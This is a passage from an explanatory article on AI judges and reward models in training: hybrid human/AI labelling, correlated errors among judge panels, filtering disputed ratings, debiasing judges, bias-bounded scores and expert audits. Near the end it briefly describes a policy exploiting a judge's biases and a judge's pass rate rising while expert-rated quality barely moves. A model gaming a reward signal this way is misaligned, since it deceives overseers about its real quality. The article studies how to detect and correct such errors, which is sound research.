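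In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) choose which cases to send to human annotators based on expected benefit instead of confidence. They train a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mixture of human and AI labels, then use it to search for the best mixture. In principle, this could send people a pair the judge is confident about, if human labels have helped on similar pairs. But they measure the benefit on a benchmark, so the method can't account for errors the benchmark misses.

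### Learning where cheap verdicts go wrong

Expert labels can also correct AI labels on cases that no expert has seen. *Meta-Router* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose between an expensive model and a cheap one for each query. A small set of queries has trusted scores for the difference in quality between the two models' answers. A larger set has only preference verdicts, which are cheaper to collect and are recorded as 1 if the expensive model's answer is better, 0 for a tie and −1 if it is worse.

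The method estimates a correction that depends on the query:

corrected verdict = cheap verdict + estimated gap for queries like this one

Suppose the cheap judge scores two answers about medication as a tie, but on similar questions experts favour the expensive model by 0.4 more than the judge does. The corrected verdict is 0.4 in favour of the expensive model. For a question about booking an appointment, the correction might be close to zero. The router trains on both the expert scores and the corrected verdicts.

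Each query has either an expert score or a cheap verdict, so nobody can observe the gap between the two directly. Medical researchers face a similar problem, because a patient either receives a treatment or doesn't. Zhang and colleagues adapt a method for estimating treatment effects, with expert grading as the treatment. Their best version predicts the score or verdict each query would normally receive and the chance that an expert graded it. It then looks for the gap that best explains the differences between these predictions and the actual results.

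Measuring an AI judge's errors against expert grades requires overlap between the queries the experts grade and those the judge grades. If experts grade only questions with clear answers, while the judge grades requests for emotional support, the data can't show how far the judge's verdicts on those requests are from the experts'.

The researchers tested the method on HealthBench with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the expensive model and Gemma 3 12B as the cheap one. Their routers did better than routers trained on the trusted scores alone, especially when those scores were few. Simply pooling the two kinds of label helped little, even with 1,000 trusted scores.

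GPT-5-mini produced the trusted scores using physicians' rubrics and the unguided verdicts without them; no physician scored the answers. The experiment shows that the method can bring one model's unguided verdicts closer to its rubric-based scores. If GPT-5-mini makes the same mistake about an answer with and without the rubric, the experiment can't detect it.

The method would be harder to use for training a policy. A router chooses between two models that don't change, so the query may be enough to predict the judge's error. A policy's responses change throughout training, so a correction learned from early responses may not work for later ones.

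### Nine judges worth about two

A panel of judges needs no human labels. The case for panels goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, provided that every voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent.

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers. In the main experiment, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and their most common answer served as the reference.

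To measure how much independent information the panel provided, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, n_eff is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, so the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise n_eff above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

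The table compares the accuracy of the panel's majority vote with that of its most accurate member and with the accuracy Kohli estimates nine independent judges would reach. Of the four, RewardBench is the most similar to what a judge does in training.

| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
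| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing a response (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never did meaningfully better than the best judge. But a developer can't identify the best judge without reference labels, and on MNLI the average judge was right only 67.5% of the time. A panel may therefore be safer than a single judge picked at random.

Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Having the judges write out their reasoning made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number of independent judges (n_eff) to 1.94. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or by estimates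 of their typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

Some of the correlation may come from ambiguous sentences, where all nine judges can miss a narrow human majority. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes (n_eff). By a rougher estimate, panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8. If models' mistakes become more similar as ability rises, as Goel and colleagues found, panels of newer models may be even less independent. But all four tasks have a fixed set of answers, so n_eff could be quite different for judging stories or condolence letters.

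Disagreement among the judges was a useful sign of error. On MNLI, they agreed unanimously on 319 pairs but were wrong on about 29 of them (9.1%). They split on the other 681, and the majority was wrong on about 251. Sending every split decision to people would catch about 90% of the panel's errors, but people would have to label more than two-thirds of the pairs, and the roughly 29 unanimous errors would remain.

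### Dropping responses on which judges disagree

A developer can also leave disputed responses out of training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Judging the Judges*, using the medical and science rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on ratings from one or two judges and tested it on HealthBench.

| Source of the reward | Judges | HealthBench score |
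|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.257 |
| Single judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| Single judge | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| Single judge | GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Plain average | Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.307 |
| Plain average, disputed responses dropped | Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.347 |
| Weighted by confidence | DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | 0.330 |
| Weighted by confidence, disputed responses dropped | DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | 0.364 |

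The confidence weights come from the probabilities that a judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5. The judge's overall rating is the average of the five ratings, weighted by those probabilities, and its confidence weight is 1/(1 + variance). If one judge puts all its probability on 4, its weight is 1. If the other splits its probability equally between 1 and 5, its overall rating is 3, its variance is 4 and its weight is 0.2. The combined rating is (4 + 0.2 × 3)/1.2, or about 3.8, whereas a plain average would be 3.5.

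The filter applies when the two ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale. For medicine, the threshold was 30%, or 1.2 points on a five-point scale. The disputed response then receives the average reward of the undisputed responses to the same prompt, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

Liu and colleagues, like Kohli, found that simply combining two judges didn't beat the better one. Their improvement came from discarding some ratings, which a majority vote doesn't allow. Kohli's panel was far less accurate when its members disagreed, which suggests why discarding ratings could work.

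The size of the improvement is uncertain. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with no filter, 0.273 when the filter dropped 2% of responses, 0.330 at 5% and 0.301 at 9%. The drop at 2% followed by a gain at 5% has no obvious explanation, so much of this may be variation between training runs. The researchers also used these prompts to choose the 5% setting, which may have inflated the final HealthBench scores. On GPQA Diamond, where they chose the setting on separate questions, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

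GPT-4o mini supplied some of the rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers. The same ensemble still came first when GLM-5.3-Flash graded them instead, so GPT-4o mini's bias toward its own standards is unlikely to fully explain the ensemble's lead.

A policy trained by relying on whichever judge was more confident scored 0.198 on the 1,000 prompts, well below the untrained model's 0.266. In this experiment, a high probability for a single rating was evidently a poor guide to whether the rating was right.

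The filter can discard the ratings that a developer most needs. Suppose one judge rates the sumatriptan answer 1 because triptans are dangerous after a heart attack, while the other rates it 5. The filter removes the answer, so the policy learns nothing from the correct rating. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could exclude cases where only one judge detects a safety problem. If both judges miss the danger and rate the answer 5, it stays in the training data with a high reward.

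Sending disputed responses to experts would preserve those warnings. With eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, 5% is 8,000. Doctors probably couldn't read them all, but they could start with those where one judge gave the lowest possible rating.

### Training judges to ignore known biases

A developer who knows that a judge overvalues some feature can train the judge to ignore it. Zhou and colleagues did this for the 12 biases in their benchmark. They created worse responses that had the misleading feature, such as an impressive citation or a confident tone, and trained judges to reject them. They used reinforcement learning for judges that write their verdicts. For scalar reward models, they used contrastive learning, which trains a model to separate better responses from worse ones. They report that the training reduced the biases while largely preserving the judges' general ability.

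*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge in three stages. The judge first learns by imitation to apply rubrics. It then trains on pairs of verdicts, in which the preferred verdict stays the same and the rejected one shifts when the answers' order, length, formatting or source changes. In the last stage, the judge receives a reward when its separate scores for two answers agree with its choice between them.

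The full training raised agreement with human annotators on the PandaLM test from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the debiasing stage, agreement reached 75.7%, so that stage added only about one point. This may understate its effect on the judge's robustness, since ordinary test pairs may not have features that would mislead a judge. The debiasing stage added more than three points on Yang and colleagues' own benchmark, but that benchmark came from the same process as the training data. The trained judge's separate scores still conflicted with its direct comparisons about a third of the time.

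This kind of training can change which response the judge prefers, so it can improve the labels themselves. It can't correct a bias that nobody has thought to include, and teaching a judge to disregard confident wording doesn't improve its medical knowledge. The developer also has to be right that a feature is irrelevant. Length may be a distraction in a condolence letter but necessary in a legal explanation. Even a successful correction can lead the policy to exploit a different bias, as Lamparth and colleagues showed.

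### Limiting how far a bias can move a score

Bias-bounded evaluation requires less knowledge of what causes a bias. The developer needs only a way to trigger it and measure how far the scores move. For example, Feuer and colleagues had a language model reformat responses without changing their meaning, and recorded how much each judge's scores changed. Their method then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. It guarantees that a change of the kind tested will rarely move the resulting scores by more than a chosen amount:

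Pr(change in scores > τ) ≤ δ

With τ at 0.5 and δ at 0.01, the proof requires that scores typically move by less than about 0.035 points before any noise is added. If reformatting typically moves a judge's scores by half a point, the method has to compress the scores to about 7% of their original spread, so responses that scored 8 and 6 would end up about 0.14 points apart.

Compression makes a bias smaller in points but doesn't change which response scores higher. If a judge gives a florid letter 7.5 and a better, plainer one 7, the florid letter still scores higher after both scores move towards 5. The noise may reverse that order, but it may equally reverse a correct one. According to the paper's theorem, the guarantee also holds with any smaller amount of noise, so it comes mostly from the compression.

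Feuer and colleagues tested the method on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark for ranking models. The new scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. They reasonably present this as evidence that the method preserves useful information, but a high correlation also means that any bias in the original rankings has largely survived. They don't claim that the scores become more accurate. The guarantee covers biases that the developer hasn't measured only if their effects are no larger than those of the measured ones.

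The method is better suited to reporting a judge's uncertainty than to training. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation would undo the compression, and the noise would tend to average out over many prompts, so the policy would still learn from the original bias.

### An audit during training

Any automatic remedy can miss an error that the developer didn't anticipate or that all the judges share. A human audit is the best chance of finding such an error, provided it examines the policy's current responses. It should therefore sample responses from the starting model and from several later versions. If the developer has added a length penalty or retrained the judge, the audit should also cover a policy trained without that change.

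The sample needs a fixed number of responses from each important kind of task. If requests for strict sonnets make up 1% of prompts, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten. Experts should help choose the groups, because a model's task labels may omit an important distinction, such as whether a patient asking about migraines has had a heart attack. A developer could take 100 responses from each group and weight the results by how common the groups are. Even if experts find no serious mistakes in 100 responses, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

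Within each group, some responses should be chosen at random, including ones on which the judges were confident and unanimous. Others should come from the responses on which the judges disagreed and from the highest-scoring responses, which training reinforces most strongly.

The experts shouldn't have written the rubrics or supplied the training labels, and they shouldn't see the judge's scores or know which version of the policy wrote each response. At least two experts should review each response, so that the developer can tell a judge's error from a difference of opinion. For creative writing, they should also read many pieces by the same policy together, to catch repeated formulas. If the developer later uses some of the experts' verdicts for training, the next audit will need new cases.

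Developers should track the gap between the judge's pass rate and the experts' pass rate in each group. Suppose the judge's pass rate for medical answers rises from 70% to 85% during training, while the experts' rate rises only from 58% to 59%. The gap has grown from 12 points to 26, and nearly all of the apparent improvement is an error in the score. The developer should stop training on that score and have the experts read the answers that they failed but the judge passed.

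Suppose such an audit covered ten groups, with 100 responses per group from each of three versions of the policy. Having two experts judge each response would require 6,000 judgments, or 500 hours of work at five minutes per judgment. A developer without that much expert time could audit fewer groups, starting with those where a wrong answer would do the most harm.
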